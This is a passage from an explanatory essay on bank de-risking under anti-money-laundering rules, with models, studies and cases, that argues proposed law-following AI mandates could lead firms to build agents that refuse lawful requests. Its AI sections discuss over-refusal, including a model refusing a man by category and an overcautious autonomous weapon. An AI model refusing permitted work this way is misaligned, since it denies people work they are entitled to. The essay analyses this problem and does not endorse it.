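# Bank De-risking and the Danger That Legal Mandates Will Make AI Refuse Lawful Requests

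## What banks must do about money laundering, and what a law-following AI mandate would require

A bank de-risks when it ends or restricts business with a whole class of customers, such as money-transfer shops or charities working in war zones, because some of them might be moving criminal money. Many of the customers who lose their accounts this way have broken no law. Banks de-risk under statutes that punish them for serving criminals but seldom for turning honest people away. Some legal scholars now propose a similar statute for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on someone's behalf. It would require the agents to refuse to break the law. A company under such a statute might be as cautious as many banks were and build agents that refuse a good deal of lawful work.

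### A bank's duties, from the first visit to the last

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies or purchases until they appear to have a legitimate source. Most countries base their rules against it on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. FATF cannot legislate, so governments write its forty Recommendations into national law, and assessors from other countries then examine how well each government has done so. A country that does badly can be put on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it. Details vary by country, but banks carry out their anti-money-laundering (AML) duties towards a customer in much the same order everywhere.

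A bank must first identify anyone who asks to open an account and check their identity against reliable, independent evidence such as a passport. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for its beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank also has to ask what the account is for, so that staff know what normal activity looks like and can compare it with what happens later. A bakery, for example, might say it expects to deposit its daily takings and pay a flour supplier.

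The bank uses these answers to rate the customer's risk. A cash-heavy trade, links to countries with weak controls, and an ownership structure that is hard to explain all raise the rating. The higher the rating, the more thorough the bank's checks. Simplified checks may be enough for a pensioner with one source of income. For a foreign minister, the bank must ask where the money came from, and a senior manager must approve the account. FATF calls matching checks to each customer's risk the risk-based approach. It spares most people a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves the bank to make a judgement that a supervisor may later call wrong.

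Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Software flags transactions that don't fit the customer's expected pattern or that resemble known laundering methods, such as a series of cash deposits each just below the amount the bank would have to report to the government. Staff then review the flagged transactions and try to work out which have an innocent explanation.

A bank that suspects that money comes from crime or will pay for terrorism must send a suspicious activity report to the national authority that collects such reports. Suspicion requires much less evidence than proof. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts behind the suspicion. The report is confidential, and a bank that tips off the customer breaks the law. The customer may therefore never learn that a report exists, and may get no useful answer when they ask why the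 bank has become difficult. Filing a report does not by itself require the bank to close the account.

FATF's standards require banks to refuse or drop customers only in limited circumstances. A bank that cannot complete its identification checks must not open the account or carry out the transaction. If the customer already has an account, the bank must end the relationship and consider filing a report. If the checks succeed but the customer looks risky, FATF requires the bank to end the relationship only case by case, when it cannot mitigate the risk, according to the Council of Europe's guidance page *De-risking*. The Council is a human rights organisation that also runs a body that evaluates anti-money-laundering rules.

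### De-risking and debanking

According to the Council of Europe, FATF defines de-risking as a financial institution terminating or restricting business with clients or categories of clients to avoid risk instead of managing it. A bank follows the risk-based approach if it studies the books of one money transmitter (a non-bank business that sends money for customers, often migrants' remittances), finds that it cannot trace the funds, and closes the account. If it closes the account of every money transmitter without examining any of them, it is de-risking, and FATF has said repeatedly that its standards do not call for this.

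AML law is one of several causes of de-risking. The Council of Europe lists heightened regulatory expectations alongside concerns about profitability, prudential requirements (rules meant to keep banks solvent), anxiety after the global financial crisis and worry about reputation. These causes overlap. A bank may drop a small remittance company because its fees don't cover the checks the law requires, which is a matter of both profit and regulation. Anyone who blames a particular wave of closures on the law alone has to account for this overlap.

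Debanking is a broader term than de-risking. It covers any closure or refusal of a bank account against the customer's wishes, whatever the motive, including reputation and politics. The British private bank Coutts debanked the politician Nigel Farage, and the dispute became a national scandal in 2023. This was not de-risking, because Coutts had considered him individually rather than dropping a whole class of customers. Newspapers and politicians often treat the two words as synonyms, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. A ban on closing accounts over political opinions would not help a remittance company whose bank has decided that the whole trade isn't worth the trouble.

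### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law should require AI agents to be designed to obey the law, at least where the stakes are high. They have in mind agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as an expert, though they accept that a statute would need a less demanding definition. They describe two ways such an agent could be loyal to its principal, the person giving it instructions. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when that serves the principal, and breaks it when the gain looks worth the risk. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and also avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If told to cut a company's tax bill, for example, it would not forge invoices, whether or not it was asked to.

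O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of current models to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. The agent would work out which laws apply and decline to act where they forbid it. Agents would have legal duties without being legal persons, and people and companies would have duties to make sure that the agents comply. The article gives four samples of these human and corporate duties, one for each stage of an agent's life cycle.

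| Activity | Sample duty | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | Take reasonable care to ensure that it is law-following | Carelessness |
| Possessing an agent | Do not knowingly possess one that is not law-following, subject to listed exceptions | Knowledge |
| Deploying an agent, roughly making it available for others to use | Answer for it if it is not law-following | None: liability is strict |
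| Using an agent | Do not knowingly use one that is not law-following | Knowledge |

The four duties differ greatly in severity. Under the first, a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested and trained its agent sensibly. A deployer under the third would have no such defence, because it would be strictly liable however careful it had been. It would breach that duty by deploying an agent that is not law-following, so a single illegal act by a generally well-behaved agent need not be a breach. But a court would still have to decide whether the agent was law-following, and an illegal act is the most obvious evidence against the deployer. An agent's refusal of a lawful request would not be evidence against the deployer, and none of the four duties mentions such requests.

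O'Keefe and colleagues consider enforcing the law after the fact through lawsuits by injured people, punitive damages against reckless developers, and civil penalties even where nobody has been harmed. They doubt that this would be enough in the most dangerous settings, where they suggest testing agents before deployment and allowing only those that reach a minimum score. But if examiners count only illegal acts, an agent that refuses every request will get a perfect score.

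The proposal calls for such tests first for agents in government roles where lawlessness would threaten life, liberty and the rule of law, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, which makes liability a weak check on them. It leaves open whether to require the tests for private companies. It cites a public interest in having private agents obey the most basic laws, but also the risk that a badly designed system of official approval could seriously intrude on innovation and personal liberty. Milder options include making developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow. The comparison with de-risking bears mainly on the undecided question of private companies, because the businesses most likely to behave like nervous banks are private ones with paying customers.

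O'Keefe and colleagues also do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They put central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence) ahead of niche rules, and note that it matters far more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They are also open to letting an agent take some actions that it judges may be illegal. One method they discuss is having the agent predict how a court would rule.

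How much legal risk a statute tolerates would greatly affect ordinary users. An agent that refuses anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being illegal would refuse all of a hundred requests that each carry a 2 per cent chance. If those estimates are right, about 98 of the requests would be lawful. With a 10 per cent threshold, the agent would carry out all hundred, including about two illegal ones.

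Over-refusal is an AI system's refusal of a lawful request that it should have fulfilled. Refusing those 98 requests would be over-refusal if the agent should have carried them out, but a company may have good reasons to decline some lawful requests. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, May 2026) says that developers already have to avoid both over-refusal, which makes a product less useful without making anyone safer, and "underrefusal", which lets the system assist foreseeably destructive behaviour. It adds that how developers handle this trade-off may decide whether people accept law-following AI as a reasonable constraint. The passage treats over-refusal as a matter of product design and does not discuss how legal liability would affect that design.

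Two other passages in the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describe wrongful refusals without using the term. In one, a model learns from its training data that men commit more violent crime than women, so it denies a man a request it would have granted a woman. Refusing people by category in this way is close to what a de-risking bank does. In the other, an autonomous weapon is so cautious about the laws of war that it will not engage a lawful target, which endangers the allied soldiers depending on it.

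### Where legislation stood in December 2026

No legislature appears to have enacted a law-following mandate by early December 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring dated 18 November, covers more than a dozen US federal bills and frameworks on AI. As the firm describes them, none would require developers to build agents that follow the law in general.

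Several bills cover part of what a law-following mandate would require. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, which is liability after the fact for one kind of illegal act. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reported in September that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents on an organisation's network. The FRONTIER Act would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without its Republican co-author.

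The wording closest to the first sample duty comes from the Senate. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described senators debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Both duties require reasonable care, but the senators' duty concerns harm, while the one from O'Keefe and colleagues concerns illegality.

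Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would instead require AI agents to act in the user's best interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. That is a duty of loyalty to the customer, and a needless refusal might itself breach it. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls the bill the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents.

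The AI accord that company leaders signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats could write binding rules when they take over Congress in 2027, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects this to be difficult and notes Trump's hostility to anything that might hinder the industry.

A Florida proposal would put AI companies in a position much more like that of banks. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that any company that owns, controls or distributes a product that participates in a crime would be liable, and could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor or suspension from doing business in the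 state. Legislators will not take up the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. Uthmeier released no details when he announced the plan, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* noted that it was unclear what would count as participating in a crime and how companies should tell lawful users from unlawful ones.

A company in that position can easily protect itself by refusing whenever it is unsure. Neither the plan as announced nor the four sample duties penalize it for doing so. If the law punishes a firm only for failing to refuse, the firm has an incentive to refuse lawful requests too.

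## Why a duty to prevent crime leads firms to refuse whole classes of customers

A bank that serves a risky trade, such as small money transmitters, usually knows that a few of its customers are criminals but can't tell which ones without looking into each. It will keep serving the trade if that pays better than turning everyone away, which is to say when

m − k − pqF > −r

The letters stand for amounts the bank could in principle estimate:

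- m is the yearly margin the bank earns on a customer, before the costs below
- k is the cost of reviewing that customer individually
- p is the share of criminals who remain among the customers it serves
- q is the chance that one of those criminals leads to a penalty
- F is the size of the penalty
- r is what it costs the bank to refuse a lawful customer

The expected penalty per customer is pqF. The term r excludes the lost margin, which the left side already counts, and is normally close to zero. The legal scholars de Koker and Casanovas (2024) point out in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* that supervisors seldom examine why a bank turned somebody away. In many places, no binding rule obliges a bank to keep a customer whose risk it could manage. The customer bears the harm of losing the account, so the bank can leave it out of this calculation.

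### A worked example

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000 customers in one trade and earns $3,000 a year on each. Ten of them (1 per cent) are criminals. Each criminal who remains a customer exposes the bank to a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty. Individual review would catch nine of the ten, leaving one, or about 0.1 per cent of customers.

| What the bank does | Margin | Cost of review | Expected penalty | Result per customer |
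|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves everyone without review | $3,000 | $0 | $5,000 | −$2,000 |
| Reviews at $2,000 each, then serves | $3,000 | $2,000 | $500 | +$500 |
| Reviews at $3,000 each, then serves | $3,000 | $3,000 | $500 | −$500 |
| Refuses everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(The table ignores the small margin the bank loses on the nine criminals it removes.)

If a review costs $2,000, the bank reviews each customer, as the risk-based approach requires. If a review costs $3,000, the bank refuses all 1,000 customers, including the 990 who are lawful. It may have no prejudice against the trade and know that nearly all of these customers are honest, but identifying the honest ones would cost more than the customers bring in.

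Starting from a $3,000 review, we can change one term at a time. A safe harbour, which promises the bank no penalty over a customer it has properly reviewed, removes the $500 expected penalty. That only brings the bank to break-even, so it still has little reason to serve these customers. Cutting the cost of review by $1,000 turns the $500 loss into a $500 profit, so the bank serves them. The bank also serves them if each lawful customer it refuses costs it $1,000, because refusing the whole trade would then cost $990,000, or $990 per customer, compared with a $500 loss on each customer served. But it still loses money on these customers, and will look for a way to pass the loss on or leave the business.

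The safe harbour helps little in this example because of the figures used. If the review had cost $2,800, the same safe harbour would have turned a $300 loss into a $200 profit. The bank could also raise its fees by a little over $500, if its customers could afford it.

Lowering the fine can lead a bank to review its customers instead of refusing them all, but only if reviews are cheap enough. Suppose a review costs $2,000. With a fine below about $4.4 million, the bank makes more money by skipping the reviews and serving everyone, criminals included. Between $4.4 million and $20 million, it reviews its customers and keeps the lawful ones. Above $20 million, it refuses everyone. But if a review costs $3,000, the bank serves everyone unchecked when the fine is below $6 million and refuses everyone when it is above. In that case, a legislature could not get the bank to review its customers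 and keep the lawful ones by adjusting the fine alone.

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

The economist Előd Takáts found a similar upper limit on useful fines when he studied suspicious activity reports. He describes his paper, *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), as the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody listens when the wolf comes.

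The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is probably legitimate. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it receives an imperfect warning signal that is either high or low. It then decides whether to file a report, which takes some staff time. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. The bank pays a fine if investigators prove laundering that it didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent transaction.

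In another invented example, ten of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. It is high for nine of the ten laundering transactions and for 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. A bank that reports only the high signals sends 108 reports, of which one in twelve is laundering. The 892 transactions it does not report include one that is laundering. The reports are useful to investigators, who can concentrate on those 108 transactions.

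Whether the bank also reports the other 892 depends on the size of the fine. Suppose that investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering and that a report costs $100 to write. The chance that any one of the 892 leads to a fine is then 1 in 8,920. With a fine of $500,000, the bank expects to lose about $56 by staying silent, which is less than the cost of reporting. With a fine of $2 million, it expects to lose about $224, so it reports. The same calculation applies to every low-signal transaction, so at the larger fine the bank reports all 1,000.

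Investigators now receive 1,000 reports, one in a hundred of which involves laundering. They already knew that proportion before the bank reported anything. The bank still spends money on monitoring, but its findings no longer reach anyone. Takáts therefore ranks this outcome below having no fines at all. In his model, successful prosecutions first rise with the fine and then, once the bank reports everything, fall back to the level they would have with no reports.

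Takáts argues that the government should lower fines until only suspicious transactions are worth reporting, but not to zero, because the bank would then stop monitoring. The government should also consider charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $200 fee would raise the cost of a report to $300, and a $2 million fine would no longer make the bank report transactions it thinks are innocent. Fees matter most when reporting is cheap and monitoring is expensive. Any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would then also make it report everything, so lowering the fine can't solve both problems. Takáts suggests returning the fees to the banking industry, since they are meant to discourage needless reports, not raise revenue. He also raises the idea of a fine-free period for banks that report well.

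Takáts concluded that, contrary to most political instincts, the fine on banks should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate harder when more is at stake, so a bank that fails to report is already more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well can lead the bank to report everything. Takáts thought the United States had made this mistake after the September 2001 attacks, when the Patriot Act increased penalties.

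The American figures Takáts gathered fit his theory. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004 for failing to report. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors moving to terrorism cases, and Takáts concedes that the evidence is scattered.

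The bank in his model cannot turn customers away, so the model does not directly predict account closures. But the one-sided fine can also lead banks to close accounts. A bank that fears being punished for missing a criminal can report the customer, refuse the customer, or do both. Reporting does not fully protect the bank, because regulators also judge whether its systems for spotting crime were good enough. If it did, many banks would presumably file a report and keep the customer. Reports also take time, which FinCEN estimated at between half an hour and three hours each. A customer who triggers repeated reports becomes expensive to keep, and closing the account spares the bank both the expense and the worry about being punished.

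Takáts expected the same thing to happen wherever the law punishes only omissions. Someone injured by a product can sue the manufacturer for leaving off a warning. Unnecessary warnings injure nobody in particular, although customers stop reading a label that has too many.

### Evidence from Italy and the Netherlands

If pressure from the authorities always made banks report too many harmless transactions, the quality of reports should fall after an inspection. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with confidential data on 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. The paper compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at uninspected ones, giving more weight to the uninspected banks that most resembled the inspected ones.

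Inspected banks filed about 18 per cent more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk in each, and the share it rated high-risk did not measurably change. Most of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, even if only a letter of reprimand, while inspections with no consequences made little difference.

The banks' own risk ratings gave a better picture than the official ones, with high-risk reports rising by 17 per cent and low-risk reports by 7 per cent. Gara and colleagues could not tell whether the banks had become better at spotting crime or just wanted to look as though they had. The journal version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports and found that the increase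 included reports that were useful to them.

This is good evidence against the idea that any tightening of supervision ruins the information banks provide. It is weaker evidence against Takáts's model, in which banks over-report only when fines exceed a certain level, because fines in Italy may have been below that level. Inspectors also point out particular transactions a bank missed, which may teach it something a larger fine would not. And because the authorities chose which banks to inspect, the comparison depends on whether the researchers accounted for the reasons behind those choices.

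A second Italian study, *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had told banks to judge risk for themselves instead of applying standard criteria. In its model, a bank chooses how much evidence it needs before it files a report. The threshold that best deters launderers usually differs from the one that produces the fewest mistakes, so a country may gain deterrence but also get more false alarms.

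Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues concluded that Italian banks had lowered their threshold for reporting suspected laundering. They suggest that banks did this because the law punished them severely for missing a launderer but did not formally punish them for over-reporting. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5 per cent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7 per cent in 2009 and 13.1 per cent in 2010. The figure dropped to 4 per cent in 2011, which they attribute to a new computer system at the unit and not to better reports.

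If that explanation is right, the dismissal rate measures the unit's working methods as well as the banks' accuracy. The researchers also had no data on laundering that banks missed, and inferred from their model that it had decreased. They estimated the banks' threshold from the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so it correlates with the number of reports partly because of how they calculated it. The study makes a rise in false alarms plausible for two or three years after the reform, but does not establish that the rise lasted longer.

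The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. If reports rise by 18 per cent and the proportion of weak ones stays the same, weak reports also rise by 18 per cent. Investigators may be content with that, but more low-risk customers come under suspicion. Neither study counted closed accounts, so neither shows how many of those customers lost theirs.

The Netherlands looked like an exception for a while. Unger and van Waarden's 2009 article *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* compared countries that had moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach. In most of them, banks filed more reports of lower quality because they feared sanctions for not reporting, but Dutch banks filed fewer and better ones. Unger and van Waarden attributed this to legal culture, as American authorities relied on adversarial proceedings and heavy sanctions, while Dutch authorities relied on informal cooperation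 with the firms they supervised.

The exception did not last. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later said that banks had tightened their rules on accepting and dropping customers and that reports of unusual transactions had risen sharply. The trade publication Vixio quotes Dutch ministers as saying that enforcement had produced "an overreaction" among both banks and supervisors, with a disproportionate impact on customers. Dutch banks had the duty to report in both periods, but they became defensive after the authorities took a harder line. This suggests that how the duty is enforced matters at least as much as the duty itself, though one country's history can't isolate the cause.

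### Why South African banks did more than the law asked

A bank's decisions pass through compliance officers, who have their own instructions and careers to think about. The inequality leaves them out by treating the bank as a single calculating owner. In a South African study begun in 2011 and published by de Koker and Symington, researchers interviewed compliance officers about why their banks were stricter than the law required. The regulations allowed simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, but many banks were not using them. The researchers then discussed the findings with the officers and with regulators at two workshops. They identified 14 reasons for the banks' strictness.

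One reason was fear of punishment. Officers worried that a failure would bring penalties on the bank and hurt their own careers. Some thought the supervisor did not tolerate mistakes. Others hoped that a cautious record would earn them informal advice, and leniency if something went wrong later.

Unclear law had a similar effect. Where a regulation could mean several things, officers designed procedures to satisfy every possible meaning. They also prepared for tougher laws, which they expected because South Africa fell short of FATF's standards in some respects. They saw little point in rebuilding their systems around a concession that the government might soon withdraw.

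Several of the reasons had little to do with fear. Changing a bank's computer systems could take years. Simpler checks gave marketing departments less information about customers and could allow identity fraud. Foreign-owned banks followed the stricter rules of their parent companies' countries. Some officers thought banks should be conservative.

Where the law gave banks discretion, senior managers seldom let branch staff use it, because they thought it would be too hard to make sure staff used it correctly. They wrote general rules instead, which tended to be more rigid than the regulation. This finding helps to explain why banks act against whole classes of customers. A customer with an unusual but innocent explanation may therefore be talking to somebody who has no authority to accept it.

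The study covered extra checks on low-risk customers, not account closures, and took place when South African law still consisted of fairly specific rules. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same pressures operate under the risk-based approach and help to drive closures. The interviews did not test this claim, but it is reasonable. Excessive checks raise k in the inequality, so a customer who was profitable with the checks the law requires may become unprofitable when the bank adds its own.

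The interviews also give reason to expect less from changing the penalties. Even under a more lenient supervisor, a bank can't apply a simpler check if its software doesn't support one.

### Vague standards and very large penalties

Lawmakers left "suspicion" vague on purpose. According to Takáts, launderers could use a precise definition to work out exactly what to avoid, while a vague one forces banks to keep learning. But the vagueness also means a bank can't be sure it has done enough. In 1986 work on uncertain legal standards, cited by de Koker and Casanovas, Craswell and Calfee found that people who face large penalties and unclear rules may do more than the law requires to reduce their chance of punishment.

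The risk-based approach creates the same difficulty, because it does not tell a bank which checks will satisfy an examiner. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a US firm, argue in Consumer Finance Monitor that this invites judgement by hindsight, because the checks look inadequate once a customer turns out to be a launderer. In the inequality, vagueness raises q, because even a careful bank may face a penalty for the criminal it missed. In the version of the example where a review costs $2,000 and the bank makes $500 per customer, that $500 falls to zero if doubt about the standard doubles q from 5 to 10 per cent.

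A bank's estimate of p is often unreliable too. Banks draw on national risk assessments when they assess their own customers. A World Bank study by Ferwerda and Reuter (which de Koker and Casanovas summarise) examined 11 such assessments from eight large economies. Most relied heavily on expert opinion but ignored established methods for collecting it, and only one explained its methodology. De Koker and Casanovas add that assessors often treat a $100 transaction as having consequences as grave as a $100,000 one. This makes small customers look more dangerous than they are.

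The size of the penalties is another reason firms refuse customers. In the early 2000s, a $50 million penalty against the American bank AmSouth was big enough to alarm the industry. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.92 billion after Mexican drug money had passed through its accounts, and in 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay close to $8.9 billion for dealing with countries and organisations under US sanctions. De Koker and Casanovas say that these two cases made the global industry less willing to take risks.

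These were exceptional cases, and neither shows that a bank would pay billions for one bad customer it had reviewed in good faith. But a very large F matters even when q is tiny. If a review costs $2,000 and the penalty is the size of HSBC's, the bank in the example would serve the trade only if it thought each criminal it missed had less than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of bringing that penalty. Few compliance officers could defend such a precise estimate, so it's easier to avoid the trade.

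Some of the potential loss is damage to a bank's reputation rather than fines. In a 2016 New Zealand case, a remittance company called E-Trans challenged Kiwibank's right to close its account. The judge, Heath J, observed that several worthwhile public policies were in conflict. By making businesses such as Kiwibank report under anti-money-laundering law, parliament had reduced the risk of laundering but created a risk to the banks' reputations. De Koker and Casanovas note that banks often cite reputation but rarely put a figure on it. A bank that did would add it to F, and a safe harbour that covered only official penalties would not remove it.

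### Whether profit or regulation drives closures

The main objection to this explanation is that banks close accounts because the accounts make too little money. The US Treasury took that view in its April 2023 de-risking strategy, which Congress had ordered. A few weeks later, Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, summarised the finding that profitability is the primary factor in banks' decisions. The Treasury had consulted more than three dozen organisations, including banks, regulators and non-profits, so the finding deserves to be taken seriously.

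The reply is that the cost of compliance is part of profitability. Rosenberg said that profitability depends on, among other things, the cost of anti-money-laundering measures suited to a customer's risk. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a law firm's summary, says the Treasury's profitability factors included the expected revenue from the customer, the resources needed to meet the bank's legal duties, and the compliance costs of keeping that customer. In terms of the inequality, the Treasury found that banks look at the whole left side, which includes k. Critics say that k and pqF make the left side negative, which is consistent with the Treasury's finding.

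Davis Polk accuses the Treasury of playing down the government's role in de-risking, and Ballard Spahr's lawyers call the Treasury's explanation arguably circular. Both firms think banks turn away whole categories of customers largely because they fear that examiners will mark them down. They see the same fear behind the more than four million suspicious activity reports that financial institutions file each year, since no one has ever been punished for filing too many. The firms earn money advising banks, which would be glad to see regulators blamed. But the Treasury also had an interest in its own explanation, because the alternative was to blame rules that it helps write and enforce.

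Banks' statements to the Treasury give the critics some support. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, banks said that they lacked guidance on what a risk-based approach means, and that they "err on the side of caution" with certain types of customer. Vixio's *US Treasury Highlights Payments Firms Struggle With De-Risking* (2023) reports that high compliance costs and risks are the most important causes of de-risking for small payments firms. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border, many gave money laundering risk as a reason for limiting accounts.

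All of this is testimony, and a bank that wants lighter regulation has a motive to blame the rules. The banks' own financial records would make the dispute easier to settle, because they could show whether, among customers who bring in the same revenue, those who need more checking are more likely to lose their accounts. De Koker and Casanovas write that banks often make claims about the cost of serving particular customers but rarely disclose a calculation, if they make one at all. So nobody can say what share of closures would have happened without the law.

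Banks would certainly refuse some customers even without a duty to prevent money laundering. A customer whose fees don't cover ordinary administration loses the bank money, and no reform of money laundering rules will change that. In the worked example, though, every customer brings in $3,000 before the costs of crime control. The bank could truthfully say that it refuses them because they are unprofitable, but it would serve them all if it had no duty to prevent laundering.

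The choice of label affects what governments think they can do about de-risking. The Treasury made recommendations, but according to Davis Polk it also said that the government has limited authority over some of the causes, especially banks' business decisions. Officials can't order a bank to find a customer profitable, but they influence how much checking the bank must do, how likely it is to be penalised for an honest mistake, and how large the penalty is, all of which affect whether the customer is profitable.

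## Which lawful customers lost their accounts, and what it cost

Banks find it hardest to check customers who handle money for other people. A remittance company collects cash from thousands of senders, a charity pays local partners abroad, and a small foreign bank sends payments for all its depositors. Shops and traders near a border are also hard to check because they take in a lot of cash that nobody can trace. Much of the evidence on who lost out when banks de-risked concerns these four groups.

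### Money transmitters serving Somalia

After two decades of civil war, Somalia had almost no banks that could receive a transfer from abroad, so Somalis overseas sent money home through money transmitters. A sender in London or Minneapolis paid cash at a shop, and the transmitter's agent in Somalia paid the family. The transmitter needed a bank account in the sender's country to reimburse the agent later.

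In 2013 Barclays, the last large British bank serving many money transmitters, told a large group of them that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the biggest transmitter serving Somalia. Barclays did not accuse Dahabshiil of any crime. The bank had adopted new criteria for the whole sector, and said that some companies lacked the checks needed to spot money laundering and terrorist financing.

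Dahabshiil had no general right to a bank account, so it sued under competition law, arguing that Barclays had abused a dominant position. In November 2013 Mr Justice Henderson of the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until trial. He had to decide only that the claim was arguable and that closing the account would hurt Dahabshiil more than keeping it open until then would hurt Barclays. The two sides settled in April 2014, before any court had ruled on whether Barclays was entitled to drop Dahabshiil, which moved to other banking arrangements.

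Merchants Bank of California, a small bank that handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of its Somali money transmitters in February 2015. Its regulator had ordered it in June 2014 to fix its anti-money-laundering controls, and in 2017 FinCEN fined it $7 million for serious failures. A bank that can't monitor a line of business properly has a decent reason to leave it. But the transmitters lost their accounts whether or not their own controls were sound, and few other banks would take them.

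In *Bank Secrecy Act*, Clements (2018) testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) about its study of remittances to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. GAO interviewed 12 of the 18 money transmitters that carried most of the money from the United States to those countries. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years. All four Somali companies had lost some accounts, and two had lost every one. Some banks gave no reason, while others said regulators had pressed them to end the relationship.

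Transmitters that kept their accounts paid more for them. Bank charges doubled or tripled in some cases, and some banks added a monthly compliance fee of between $100 and several thousand dollars. The banks told GAO that these customers brought in little profit and carried a lot of risk, and that the fees did not always cover the cost of compliance. A few banks worried that the authorities would blame them if a transmitter's customer made an illicit transfer, even if the bank had done its checks properly.

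Nine of the 12 transmitters were moving cash by courier or armoured truck, because they had lost accounts or because a truck was now cheaper than a bank. The Somali companies also sent cash abroad. This put their staff at risk of robbery and the money at risk of seizure.

Treasury officials were less alarmed. They told GAO that the volume of remittances was not falling and that the cost of sending them was not rising. Senders interviewed in the United States also reported no major difficulties, although some could not send large sums. This is good evidence that the closures did not cut off remittances generally, but weak evidence about Somalia, because the officials relied on estimates of all transfers from the United States and on a worldwide average price. Americans sent about $215 million to Somalia in 2015, compared with $1.3 billion to Haiti, so even a steep fall in transfers to Somalia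 would hardly show in the national total.

The Treasury also could not tell how much money had left the banking system. Clements said that figures from banks omitted the transfers they made for transmitters. About half the states collected figures from transmitters, but these did not distinguish money sent through a bank from money carried as cash. Travellers had to declare large amounts of cash at the border, but the declarations did not identify remittances. On this evidence, most Somali families probably kept receiving money, while the transmitters had higher costs and investigators could no longer track some of the payments.

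### Businesses on the US border with Mexico

Interviews with 12 companies can't establish how common closures are. GAO had much more evidence on the Mexican border, where it studied 33 counties in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), published four months before the testimony, GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of 406 banks about the years 2014 to 2016. The sample included all 115 banks operating in the border region. The weighted response rate was 46.5 per cent.

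GAO estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. In a separate finding that is easily confused with the first, 80 per cent of the banks that limited or did not offer accounts to certain kinds of business gave heightened attention from regulators as a reason.

| What border banks did | Reason given | Estimated share of banks |
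|---|---|---|
| Closed accounts | The bank had filed suspicious activity reports on them | 93% |
| Closed accounts | The customer did not answer the bank's questions adequately | 80% |
| Closed accounts | This type of customer could harm the bank's reputation | 68% |
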